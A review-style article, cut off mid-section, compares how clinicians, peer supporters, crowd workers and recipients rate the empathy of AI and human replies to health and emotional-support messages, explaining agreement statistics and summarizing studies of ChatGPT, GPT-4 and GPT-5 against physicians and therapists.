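# Who should rate AI emotional support? Clinicians, peer supporters, crowd workers and recipients compared

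## Who rates supportive messages, and what can each rater know?

Much emotional support, which includes listening to, comforting and advising people in distress, now happens in writing, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write a growing share of it. Researchers usually evaluate these replies by asking people to rate them for empathy or helpfulness. The raters come from four main groups. Recipients are the people in distress who get the replies. Clinicians are licensed health or mental-health professionals, such as psychiatrists and psychologists. Peer supporters are volunteers or paraprofessionals who offer non-clinical support and have often had similar troubles themselves. Crowd workers are laypeople who rate text for pay through an online platform. Anyone who rates a reply meant for somebody else is an observer, whatever their training.

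The choice of rater group matters because studies use the ratings to judge which of two AI systems is more empathic, and developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, each reply a model produces receives a score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores reflect what crowd workers like, the model will shift toward giving people in distress the kinds of replies that crowd workers prefer.

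### One message, four readers

Suppose Ruth writes that her sister has not answered her since their mother's funeral. Ruth said something about the house. Every night she writes an apology and deletes it. The reply says that losing her mother and then hearing nothing from her sister sounds very lonely, that grieving people say things they don't mean, and that she could send her sister one line tonight.

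Ruth knows things no observer can find in the text. She may have meant what she said about the house, and her sister may have asked for a month without contact. If so, the reply is wrong about Ruth and its advice is bad, even if it sounds kind. She also knows whether "lonely" describes how she feels. But she lacks an observer's distance. She has probably seen one reply where an observer has seen hundreds, and she may like a reply just because it excuses her.

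A clinician would probably notice the phrase "every night" and wonder how Ruth is sleeping and how long ago the funeral was. Clinicians have met many bereaved people and have some idea who gets worse, so they can notice when a warm reply leaves a warning sign unaddressed. But they don't know what Ruth said about the house. Clinicians also come from several professions. A psychiatrist may read the reply for risk, while a counsellor may look at whether it leaves Ruth room to talk.

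A peer supporter may have fallen out with a brother over a will and may remember which well-meant sentences stung. Recipients do value this kind of knowledge. *Mental health outcomes of a peer support programme*, a study of prosthesis and orthosis users in Cambodia, describes participants who had kept their troubles to themselves for years and found relief among people with similar impairments. Their scores for nervousness and agitation also fell. This is evidence about what peers offer in a group, but it doesn't show that a peer can judge how someone else's reply will affect the person who reads it. The peer supporter's own quarrel may also have been very different from Ruth's.

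Crowd workers know least about Ruth. They judge messages as ordinary readers would, and a researcher can hire hundreds of them in an afternoon. Their care and training vary a good deal. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, drew 200 text conversations from four collections that crowd workers had rated. In one collection, two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each conversation, with no training on record. In another, eight freelancers had up to an hour of training and feedback before they started.

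The same study compared crowd workers with "experts", who were three of the paper's own authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. They knew a great deal about supportive talk, but they took part as communication scholars, not clinicians.

None of these readers knows what happens next. If Ruth sends her sister the one-line message, her sister may answer or block her number. Ruth will find out, but a score she gives a minute after reading can't reflect the outcome, so a researcher has to go back and ask her.

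### What shows in the words

In *The empathy cycle* (1981), the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard divided empathy into three phases, which help explain why these readers see different things. In the first, resonation, a helper who is listening closely takes in what the other person feels, so that the feeling becomes vivid in the helper's own mind. In the second, expressed empathy, the helper shows that understanding in words or some other way. In the third, received empathy, the other person becomes aware of being understood.

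Each phase can succeed without the next one following. *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (Barrett-Lennard, 1993) describes a therapist who understands an anxious client but hesitates to interrupt, and the session ends before the therapist can express that understanding. When a message is sent, the other person may misunderstand it or not take it in at all. Whoever wrote to Ruth may have understood her guilt exactly and still written a sentence that she reads as an excuse.

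Observers directly see only the expressed phase. Only the helper has access to the first phase and only Ruth to the third, so an observer who scores received empathy is guessing about Ruth's experience, though the guess may be good.

In the psychotherapy research that Barrett-Lennard cites, outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy usually correlated only weakly with the client's own ratings, and sometimes not at all. Therapists' ratings of their own understanding also correlated weakly with what their clients reported. He did not think poor questionnaires could explain the pattern, since the measures were reliable, and he said a very close fit between phases would be suspect. He also theorized that received empathy should be linked more directly to a client's progress than the earlier phases are, because it is the closest to that progress in the chain. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues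 (2011) called his definition perhaps the most practical conception of empathy and used it in a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies. Their 2018 update, *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, tested ratings by clients, observers and therapists as separate predictors of how clients fared.

AI replies fit this scheme awkwardly. Barrett-Lennard did not count a response as expressed empathy if it merely mirrored the other person's words without inner resonance, so a chatbot's reply might never qualify. Someone rating text cannot apply this test, whether the writer is a chatbot or a stranger online. Researchers on written support therefore mostly use "expressed empathy" to mean the understanding and care visible in the words, whatever the writer's inner state.

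### Three questions that sound alike

A rating also depends on what the researcher asked. On some scales, raters judge whether a reply is empathic. In one wording that Kumar and colleagues reproduce, they judge whether the responses "demonstrate an understanding of the feelings of the person sharing their experience", which an observer can do from the text. On other scales, raters predict to what extent reading the response would "make the discloser feel understood". Only Ruth can say whether the reply did make her feel understood.

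The forecast's great advantage is that a researcher can check it. In the collection that supplied the second wording, people described a difficult situation in a voice recording, read a reply, and rated how heard they felt. A separate group of 1,449 crowd workers then made forecasts about the replies.

The wording of the question also affects how much observers agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the typical pair of experts in Kumar and colleagues' study reached 0.77 on whether a reply offered practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences. Raters can see advice in the text but have to infer understanding. Forecasts don't always produce such low agreement. The same experts reached about 0.60 when predicting whether the recipient would feel understood, though their agreement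 doesn't show that the predictions were correct.

Developers have begun to build these distinctions into training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, turned Barrett-Lennard's cycle into a reward. Their model first writes an analysis of the user's state and then a reply. A judge scores the analysis for resonation, the reply for expression, and the reply again, from the user's simulated point of view, for reception. After rescaling each score to run from 0 to 1, the method combines them with a harmonic mean:

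$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

With this formula, one weak score lowers the result more than it would in a plain average. A reply with scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 gets 0.5 instead of 0.75. An additional "bystander" score subtracts points for rambling and flattery.

This gives more weight to the recipient's side of the exchange than most rewards do. But GPT-4o-mini, another language model, does all the judging, and nobody in Ruth's position supplies any of the training scores, so what the method calls reception is a model's prediction of it. Wang and colleagues did run a blinded study with real users, over 70% of whom preferred their model's replies. That preference is still an opinion of the reply, and Ruth could prefer a reply that doesn't help her.

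### What counts as benefit

Benefit means an improvement in the recipient, as distinct from a good opinion of the reply. Its form and timescale vary. Ruth may feel lighter for an hour. Over some weeks, she may sleep better and score lower on a depression questionnaire, or she may do something differently, such as writing to her sister when the month is up.

*A phase model of psychotherapy outcome* (1993) describes a similar sequence in therapy. A patient's sense of well-being improves first, then symptoms ease, and daily functioning recovers last, with each step making the next more likely. If the same holds for single messages, momentary relief is valuable partly because it can lead to further improvement. That is far from certain, since the model describes courses of treatment.

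Other research gives reasons to distinguish temporary relief from lasting change. *As Strong as We Are United*, a paper on women with breast cancer, describes a theory in which a listener who comforts and validates brings temporary relief, while one who helps the person reassess what a painful event means considerably reduces its impact. In the small experiment reported in *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, messages that helped people rethink a stressful event lowered their distress and emotional support did not, though the effect depended on how people had disclosed the event beforehand. Participants nevertheless felt slightly closer to the person who sent the emotional message (2.73 against 2.28 on the closeness scale). That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.073) and deserves little weight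 alone, but it illustrates how someone could feel closer to one helper and benefit more from another.

Behaviour needs to be measured separately because people act on what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. But in another experiment it cites, few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Following advice also doesn't always help. If Ruth's sister asked for silence, messaging her tonight would be a change in Ruth's behaviour, but it would also be a setback.

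### How researchers measure agreement

Raters often disagree about even plainly worded messages. In one conversation from the study by Kumar and colleagues, a supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". One crowd worker marked this as validating the other person's emotions, another as encouraging them to say more, a third as demonstrating understanding, and a fourth, like the experts, as dismissive.

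Counting how often two raters match overstates their agreement, because some matches happen by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each call half of all replies empathic. They would match 50% of the time by chance. If they actually match 80% of the time, they have achieved 30 of the 50 percentage points possible above chance, so kappa is 0.6. Weighted kappa extends this to ordered scales, where larger gaps between ratings are worse. With the squared weights that Kumar and colleagues use, a gap between 2 and 5 counts nine times as much as a gap between 4 and 5.

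The intraclass correlation (ICC) works with more than two raters. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. An ICC of 0.80 means that four-fifths of the variation comes from those differences and the rest from disagreement and noise. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used. Only some forms give a lower ICC when one rater is always a point stricter than the others. The forms also differ in whether they estimate the reliability of a single rater or of a panel's average, which is usually higher.

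Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance. It can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. In Kumar and colleagues' study, alpha among the three experts ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across 21 rating questions, with a median of 0.55.

All these figures depend on the replies as well as the raters. If every reply in a batch is fluent and warm, there is little real difference to detect, so agreement drops even among careful raters.

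### Level, order and the link to benefit

A group of raters can be right about how high the scores should be, how the replies rank, or how scores relate to benefit, and being right about one doesn't guarantee being right about the others. An invented example has four replies, each sent to a different person in distress, with a score from 1 to 5 for each reply and the fall in that person's distress a week later.

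| Reply | Clinicians | Crowd workers | Peer supporters | Fall in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Clinicians and crowd workers rank the replies in exactly opposite orders, and weighted kappa between them is −1. Both groups' ratings average 3.5, so reporting only averages would hide the disagreement. Peer supporters rate every reply one point more harshly than clinicians do but rank the replies in the same order. Their correlation with the clinicians is 1, but weighted kappa is about 0.71 because it also penalizes the difference in level.

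Although the clinicians and peer supporters rank the replies in the same order, each group's scores correlate only modestly (0.4) with the fall in distress, shown in the last column. The four replies are made up, so they prove nothing about real clinicians or crowd workers, but the same arithmetic applies to real data.

Which of these errors matters depends on how the ratings are used. A developer who trains a model by asking raters which of two replies is better needs them to rank the replies correctly, and generous raters do no harm if they are equally generous to every reply. A study that compares a chatbot's average score from one group of raters with a human helper's average from another needs both groups to score at the same level. Crowd workers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions that Kumar and colleagues examined.

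### A limit set by random disagreement

Noise in ratings puts a ceiling on what they can predict. The rule goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, and *A standard for test reliability in group research* states it as

$$\rho_{XY} = \rho_{T(X)T(Y)}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here X could be empathy ratings and Y the recipients' later distress. The left side is the correlation a researcher will observe. The first term on the right is the correlation that error-free versions of both measures would have. The two terms under the square root are the measures' reliabilities, the share of each measure's variation that is not due to measurement error. Since neither the error-free correlation nor the reliability of Y can exceed 1, the ratings' correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' own reliability.

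If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.36, their observed correlation with distress has a ceiling of 0.6, which would take a perfect underlying link and a perfect measure of distress. With a true link of 0.5 and a distress questionnaire whose reliability is 0.81, the observed correlation is 0.27. Weighted kappa with squared weights behaves much like a single-rater ICC, so we can roughly convert the expert figures above into ceilings. The 0.77 for practical advice gives a ceiling near 0.88, and the 0.29 for communicated understanding gives one near 0.54. Averaging the scores of four people whose individual reliability is 0.36 raises the reliability to about 0.69 and the ceiling to 0.83, provided their errors are independent.

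That proviso limits the rule's usefulness, because agreement statistics count a shared bias as signal. Suppose every clinician on a panel gives an extra point to replies that name a feeling, whether or not naming it helped. The panel's agreement and calculated ceiling both rise, but its scores get no closer to how the replies affected recipients. Hiring more raters with the same bias only makes the average more stable. Kumar and colleagues raise this worry about their own evidence that crowd workers come closer than experts to recipients' ratings on some questions, because crowd workers and recipients may both inflate their scores out of politeness, and that alone could make their ratings look alike.

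## Do doctors, patients and lay readers agree about chatbot answers to health questions?

Several research teams have had doctors and patients rate the same answers to health questions, so these answers are a good place to start comparing rater groups. Most of the questions are requests for medical information, but many of the people asking are frightened, and the studies usually score empathy as well as accuracy.

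### 195 questions from a forum

The best-known study is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where health professionals with verified credentials answer strangers' questions for free. A physician had already answered each one. In December 2022 the researchers entered each question into a fresh session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

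Five licensed health professionals, in fields from pediatrics to oncology, rated the replies, with three rating each question. They saw the question with both replies side by side, in random order and without being told who wrote them. They picked the better reply and then rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic). They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, compared with 2.15 for the physicians' replies. 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies scored 4 or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

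One of the questions came from someone who had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that call for a doctor, and said only at the end that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply, and its empathy score was about twice the physician's (4.67 against 2.33). But the physician had addressed the fear immediately, and nobody asked the person who wrote the question which reply was more comforting.

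None of the patients who asked the questions rated the answers in the study by Ayers and colleagues, who acknowledge that patients might judge empathy differently. They also point out that the five raters were coauthors of the paper and that nobody had validated the empathy scale. The physicians were volunteers writing to strangers, so their replies are weak evidence of how doctors write to their own patients.

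### The same replies, read by crowd workers

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) used 65 of these questions, and both replies to each, in a study with many more raters. They recruited 2,484 people through two crowdsourcing platforms and kept the 1,454 who passed their checks. Each person read one question and one reply, and rated the reply as if they were the patient.

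Like the clinicians, the crowd workers rated ChatGPT above the physicians, but by a smaller margin. They gave ChatGPT 3.25 for empathy and the physicians 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points, compared with 1.50 among the clinicians. The set-up may explain part of the difference, because only the clinicians saw the two replies together, and a curt reply probably looks worse next to a long, kind one.

Ruben and colleagues also varied what people believed about the author. They told some participants that a chatbot had written the reply and others that a physician had, whether or not it was true. The average empathy ratings were:

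| | Told a chatbot wrote it | Told a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reply | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician's reply | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Believing that a physician had written the reply raised its score by about 0.3 points, whoever the real author was. The text itself had about three times as large an effect, and ChatGPT's replies still beat the physicians' when both were honestly labeled. ChatGPT's overall average of 3.25 doesn't quite fit these figures because it is lower than both numbers in its row, so the direction of ChatGPT's lead is more certain than its size. The label groups in the final sample were also very uneven, with 476 people who had read "chatbot" and 978 who had read "physician", all of whom had correctly recalled the label. If the groups started out at similar sizes, many people must have missed the chatbot label and dropped out, and those who remained may have been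 unusually alert to it.

A survey of hospital patients had similar results, with smaller effects. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) sent invented exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan to a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 members responded. On five-point scales, panel members were 0.30 points more satisfied with text by GPT-3.5 than with text by physicians, and felt 0.43 points better cared for. Naming AI as the author instead of a human lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points. This drop was about the same for the refill as for the possible cancer, although the researchers had expected people to mind AI less for less serious matters.

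Label effects also matter for studies that hide who wrote each reply, because raters can often guess. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared replies to questions about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise recognised 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's replies as AI. If raters in other studies guess this well, hiding the author achieves little. But correct guesses would probably have lowered the chatbot's ratings, at least among lay readers, so they are a poor explanation for its lead.

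### Fifteen studies, sorted by rater

A meta-analysis by Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies available by late 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health workers in replies to questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher.

The meta-analysis could pool 13 studies, all using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. ChatGPT scored higher on empathy, with a standardised mean difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This measure divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, so that researchers can combine studies with different scales. The meta-analysis estimates that ChatGPT would seem more empathic than a human practitioner in about 73% of head-to-head comparisons. However, the studies' results differed far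 more than chance would produce (an I² of 97%), so the average doesn't describe any particular setting well.

Both exceptions came from dermatology. In one, raters found GPT-3.5 clearly less empathic than dermatologists. In the other, researchers counted empathic phrases in chat transcripts. Clinicians used more of them than Med-PaLM 2, a model built for medical questions, although the model used more expressions of compassion.

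Howcroft and colleagues warn that every rater in the 15 studies, including the "patient" proxies, was judging replies to somebody else's question. The recipients might have given different scores, since earlier research found that health professionals and the people they treat rate empathy differently.

The review doesn't pool results by type of rater, but it gives enough detail to sort them. Positive numbers favour ChatGPT.

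| Who rated | Standardised difference in each pooled study |
|---|---|
| Health professionals only | Forum questions 1.91; laboratory results 1.44; autism 0.80; messages to a clinic 0.48 |
| Patients only | Multiple sclerosis 0.15 |
| Patients and professionals | General health questions 1.44; thyroid conditions 1.42; lupus 0.23 |
| Laypeople and professionals | Patient complaints 2.08; hospital reception 0.79; dermatology −0.99 |
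| Students and trainees | Mental health 0.97; breast reconstruction 0.83 |

The top two rows are not enough to show that chatbots impress professionals much more easily than patients, because results vary more within some rows than between them and the patients-only row contains one study. In that study, *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis compared ChatGPT's answers to just four common questions with answers written by a group of neurologists. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on an empathy questionnaire that runs from 10 to 50, and the patients were about equally satisfied with both sets of answers.

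The standardised figures also exaggerate the contrast. The 1.91 for Ayers and colleagues comes from scores averaged over three raters. Averaging reduces the spread of the scores, so the same gap in points produces a larger standardised figure.

In the mixed rows, a single number can obscure disagreement between the groups. For the lupus questions, rheumatologists reading in Chinese rated ChatGPT 0.48 points higher on a ten-point scale, while patients' ratings showed no significant difference. With the English versions, patients rated ChatGPT 1.32 points higher, while rheumatologists' ratings showed no significant difference. In the dermatology study, both groups tended to favour the dermatologists, but the difference was statistically significant only among physicians.

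A more recent meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a standardised difference of 1.02. Three of the four were already in the earlier review, so the newer analysis adds only one study. Its text reports that study's empathy scores as 3.98 and 3.95, but in the original paper these are scores for overall quality.

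### When patients and professionals rate the same replies

Two studies asked patients and doctors to score the empathy of the same replies on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the chatbot's replies scored on average than the physicians' replies, with the forum study and its replication in the top row. The cancer figures use averages calculated from the published counts of each score.

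| Replies | Lead according to professionals | Lead according to patients or crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum questions | +1.50 | +0.65 |
| German health website | +1.42 | +1.48 |
| Cancer messages asking for explanations | +1.53 | −0.06 |
| Cancer messages about treatment decisions | +0.31 | −1.37 |

The second row comes from *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, in which Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a German website where specialists answer the public. They asked GPT-4 to answer each question as a physician would. Then 64 patients from a hospital and nearby practices rated the specialists' and GPT-4's answers, as did 15 physicians, each within their own specialty. The physicians gave both sets of answers slightly higher scores than the patients did, but the gap between GPT-4 and the specialists was almost identical in the two groups' ratings. Patients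 and physicians also agreed about usefulness.

Physicians and patients differed over some individual answers. Physicians flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful, mostly for recommending too much or too little care or for explaining too little. They disagreed with each other about most of these, and in 15 of the 16 cases only one of the three specialists who read the answer flagged it. Physicians rated the flagged answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 against 4.59) and slightly lower for empathy. Patients rated them no differently from the rest, and spotting the problems could take specialist knowledge, such as the fact that gallstones over three centimetres carry a higher risk of cancer.

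Oncologists and cancer patients disagreed about how empathic GPT-4's replies were compared with doctors' replies. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists across China and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists rated the replies, as did 20 people in treatment for cancer who had consulted oncologists by text themselves. When the messages asked for an explanation of a symptom or test result, the oncologists rated GPT-4 as far more empathic than the doctors, while the patient panel saw almost no difference. When the messages were about treatment, the oncologists still rated GPT-4 slightly higher, but the patients rated it much lower, giving one of the top two empathy scores to 70% of the doctors' replies and 17% of GPT-4's.

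Medical mistakes don't seem to explain the patients' reaction. In the treatment messages, the oncologists judged 97% of GPT-4's replies fully accurate, compared with 98% of the doctors'. Yet the patients found only 51% of GPT-4's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the doctors'. The patients also thought GPT-4's replies were less complete, but the oncologists did not. Bai and colleagues suggest that long replies may have made it hard for patients to find the part that mattered, though they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that some of the doctors already knew the patients who were writing to them, while GPT-4 had only the text. When a patient asks about nausea, a doctor who remembers the patient's chemotherapy can address it, while a chatbot that doesn't know about it may suggest a change of diet. Patients who have been through treatment might well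 notice the difference and feel it as a lack of care.

Both panels agreed that GPT-4 was less empathic about treatment decisions than about explanations, and that the reverse was true of the doctors. They disagreed about how empathic GPT-4 was compared with the doctors. Each patient had to rate about a tenth of the consultations, more than 400 of them, so they were probably reading less attentively by the end.

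Neither study correlates the two groups' scores reply by reply, so it is unclear how similarly they would rank individual answers. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes a little closer, using 59 messages from Stanford's patient records. Thirty volunteers from a research registry were more satisfied with AI replies than with the clinicians' own (3.96 against 3.05 out of 5). Six clinicians rated the same AI replies, but for information quality and empathy, so the two groups' scores can't be compared directly. Kim and colleagues stress that the groups favoured different specialties. The volunteers were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, while clinicians gave their highest marks to those about endocrinology. But the volunteers' scores for those two specialties were 4.09 and 4.00, with standard errors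 of 0.14 and 0.19, so the difference could easily be chance.

In a smaller study, *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, five lay volunteers rated chatbots more empathic than urologists (3.0 against 2.1) and ranked the chatbots' replies higher, while two experts found chatbots and urologists about equally accurate. Ruben and colleagues cite another small study, in which 17 rheumatology patients liked a chatbot's answers as much as physicians' answers, but four rheumatologists liked the chatbot's answers less.

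*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers with those in a published question-and-answer book on inflammatory bowel disease. Three physicians, all coauthors of the paper, saw no difference in empathy, while three patients found the book's answers more empathic. This resembles the cancer result but deserves little weight, because there were only three patients and something in the paper is mislabelled. It describes ChatGPT as less empathic overall but reports a higher average empathy score for it (4.06 against 3.99).

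### Do raters just reward long, polite replies?

In the forum study, ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. Ayers and colleagues recognised that raters may have mistaken length for care. When they compared ChatGPT only with physician replies longer than the median, the clinicians' preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and it fell to 62.0% against the longest quarter.

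So length explains some of the lead, and perhaps more than these figures suggest, because the comparison didn't match replies for length. The longest quarter of physicians' replies started at about 62 words, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had 168 or more. We therefore don't know how the clinicians would have rated a 200-word reply from a physician.

The breast-reconstruction study in Howcroft and colleagues' review came closer to a proper test. Its researchers had ChatGPT write full and brief replies, and medical students rated them. The students found the full replies significantly more empathic than the surgical staff's, but the difference for the brief replies was not significant (p = 0.125). The study was small, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

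Kim and colleagues' results suggest that length matters mainly when a reply is too short. Readers were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, whose replies averaged 254 characters, but extra length made no significant difference among the AI replies, which averaged 1,471. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also lists length as a predictor of compassion ratings. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, the chatbots' longer replies were harder to read, and the physicians' first replies were often a series of questions. A bare question looks brief and cold to an observer, but it may start a conversation with the person who asked for help, which no rating of a single reply can capture.

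Ruben and colleagues had 11 trained students code the forum replies without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT's replies contained more validation of feelings, more reassurance and more praise for seeking help, but the largest difference was that the physicians seemed more hurried. Kind and attentive language predicted higher empathy ratings for both the physicians and ChatGPT. The coded features accounted for 62% of the variation in the physicians' empathy ratings but only 22% of the variation in ChatGPT's, so they left unexplained much of why some ChatGPT replies seemed warmer than others.

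The researchers asked raters how much empathy a reply expressed, and a sentence that acknowledges someone's fear does express some, so not all of this is rater error. A warm tone also doesn't always raise a reply's other ratings. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three senior physicians rated replies to 239 questions about autism from a Chinese consultation site. They rated GPT-4 clearly higher for empathy (3.64 against 3.13) but found the physicians' replies more useful, and chose them as the best reply in 47% of evaluations, compared with 35% for GPT-4. The objection is stronger when people treat these scores as a measure of how understood a patient would feel. In the cancer study, the oncologists rated GPT-4's fuller replies as more empathetic, but the patients mostly didn't.

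### Newer models

Nearly all this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Studies of old models are still coming out, so a recent publication date doesn't mean a study tested a recent model. For example, in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to compare a physiotherapist's reply with one from ChatGPT-4.

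In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5. They wrote three scenarios about patients close to death in intensive care, with 15 questions from the patient or family. Experienced intensive-care doctors answered the questions either alone or by revising a GPT-5 draft, and GPT-5 also answered without help. Unlike the forum volunteers, these doctors had instructions to be clear and empathetic. Fifteen physicians, 15 nurses and 15 laypeople rated the replies without knowing how each reply had been produced.

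This time, the health professionals gave the doctors alone and GPT-5 alone the same median empathy score, 3.2, and the laypeople's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Both groups gave their highest empathy ratings to the replies that a doctor had revised, with a median of 4.3 among the professionals. But individual raters often disagreed about particular replies, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.28 for a single rater's empathy score in each group.

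The result doesn't mean that GPT-5 is less empathic than its predecessors, because it was compared with doctors who had been instructed to sound kind. The forum physicians had no such instructions, so much of ChatGPT's early lead may have come from a weaker comparison group. With 45 raters and invented families, the study could also have missed a modest difference. The revised drafts went through two rounds of writing and the other replies through one, so Kokita and colleagues can't say whether the revised drafts succeeded because of GPT-5's draft or the doctors' revision.

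## Do therapists and lay readers agree about AI replies to emotional problems?

Therapists and lay readers mostly agree about single replies to emotional problems. When they aren't told who wrote a reply, both groups tend to rate the AI's higher than the human's, as doctors and patients often did with health questions. Therapists are much more critical when they read whole conversations or judge whether a reply gives advice it shouldn't. But few studies have shown both groups the same replies, and those used small numbers of professionals.

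### Lay readers and replies from a crisis line

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 556 crowd workers. Experts wrote some of the replies, but all the raters were laypeople.

The researchers made up ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of painful ones, and GPT-4 replied to each. For the first two experiments, ten crowd workers also wrote replies, and a panel of graduate students and research assistants chose the five most compassionate writers. For the last two, five volunteers from a Toronto helpline wrote the human replies. They were trained to support callers in crisis by phone, and the study recruited them as volunteers, not as licensed clinicians.

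Readers saw a GPT-4 reply and a human reply to the same account. On five-point scales, they rated whether each one reflected the person's emotional state, was compassionate and was impersonal (with that last score reversed). The averages were:

| Experiment | Human writers | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected laypeople | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Selected laypeople | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | Helpline volunteers | 4.08 | 3.47 |
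| 4 | Helpline volunteers | 3.91 | 3.41 |

In the second and third experiments, about half the readers saw labels showing which reply came from AI. The labels cut GPT-4's lead by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 points over the laypeople and from 0.83 to 0.38 over the volunteers. Everyone in the fourth experiment saw labels, and GPT-4 still led by half a point. In all four experiments, its lead was larger for painful events than for happy ones.

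In an extra comparison, readers found the helpline volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the selected laypeople. Crisis training may not show in a short written reply. A volunteer on the phone can find out whether a caller is in danger and keep them talking, but can't do either in a single message. The people in the accounts were also invented, so no reply could misjudge a real person's situation.

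*When ELIZA meets therapists* compared ChatGPT's replies with replies written by therapists. A panel of participants scored ChatGPT's replies about 6% higher (27.72 against 26.12) on the "common factors" of therapy, the helpful qualities that different kinds of therapy share.

### The same questions for crowd workers and therapists

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, came closest to directly comparing therapists with lay readers. They randomly selected 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public site where licensed therapists answer anonymous questions about problems such as depression and relationships. They paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, using each model for 30 questions.

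The raters were 150 crowd workers and 23 licensed therapists. Each read three questions, one per model, without knowing that AI might have written any of the answers. They rated how far they agreed that each answer was clear, answered the question, was "encouraging and supportive" and was "respectful, accepting, and not judging", and that they liked it overall. Therapists also rated whether it was acceptable from a professional perspective. No item measured whether the answer showed an understanding of the person, the kind of judgement on which even experts often disagree.

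Crowd workers rated all three models above the therapists on all five items, by margins that would almost never arise by chance. They rated Llama highest. Among crowd workers who had never been in therapy, Gemini's lead over the therapists was significantly smaller than ChatGPT's. Those with more than ten years of therapy rated Llama especially highly, but there were only about nine of them.

The 23 therapists also favoured every model on every item, including professional acceptability. But the researchers set a strict significance threshold of p < 0.001 because they were running many tests, and only three of the therapists' 18 comparisons met it, compared with all 15 of the crowd workers'. The therapists' three were all for Gemini, on clarity, supportiveness and professional acceptability.

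### How much can 23 therapists show?

It would be easy to conclude from these tests that therapists were less impressed than crowd workers. But a p-value depends on the number of raters as well as on how strongly they lean one way. A rough conversion removes most of the effect of sample size:

$$r = \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

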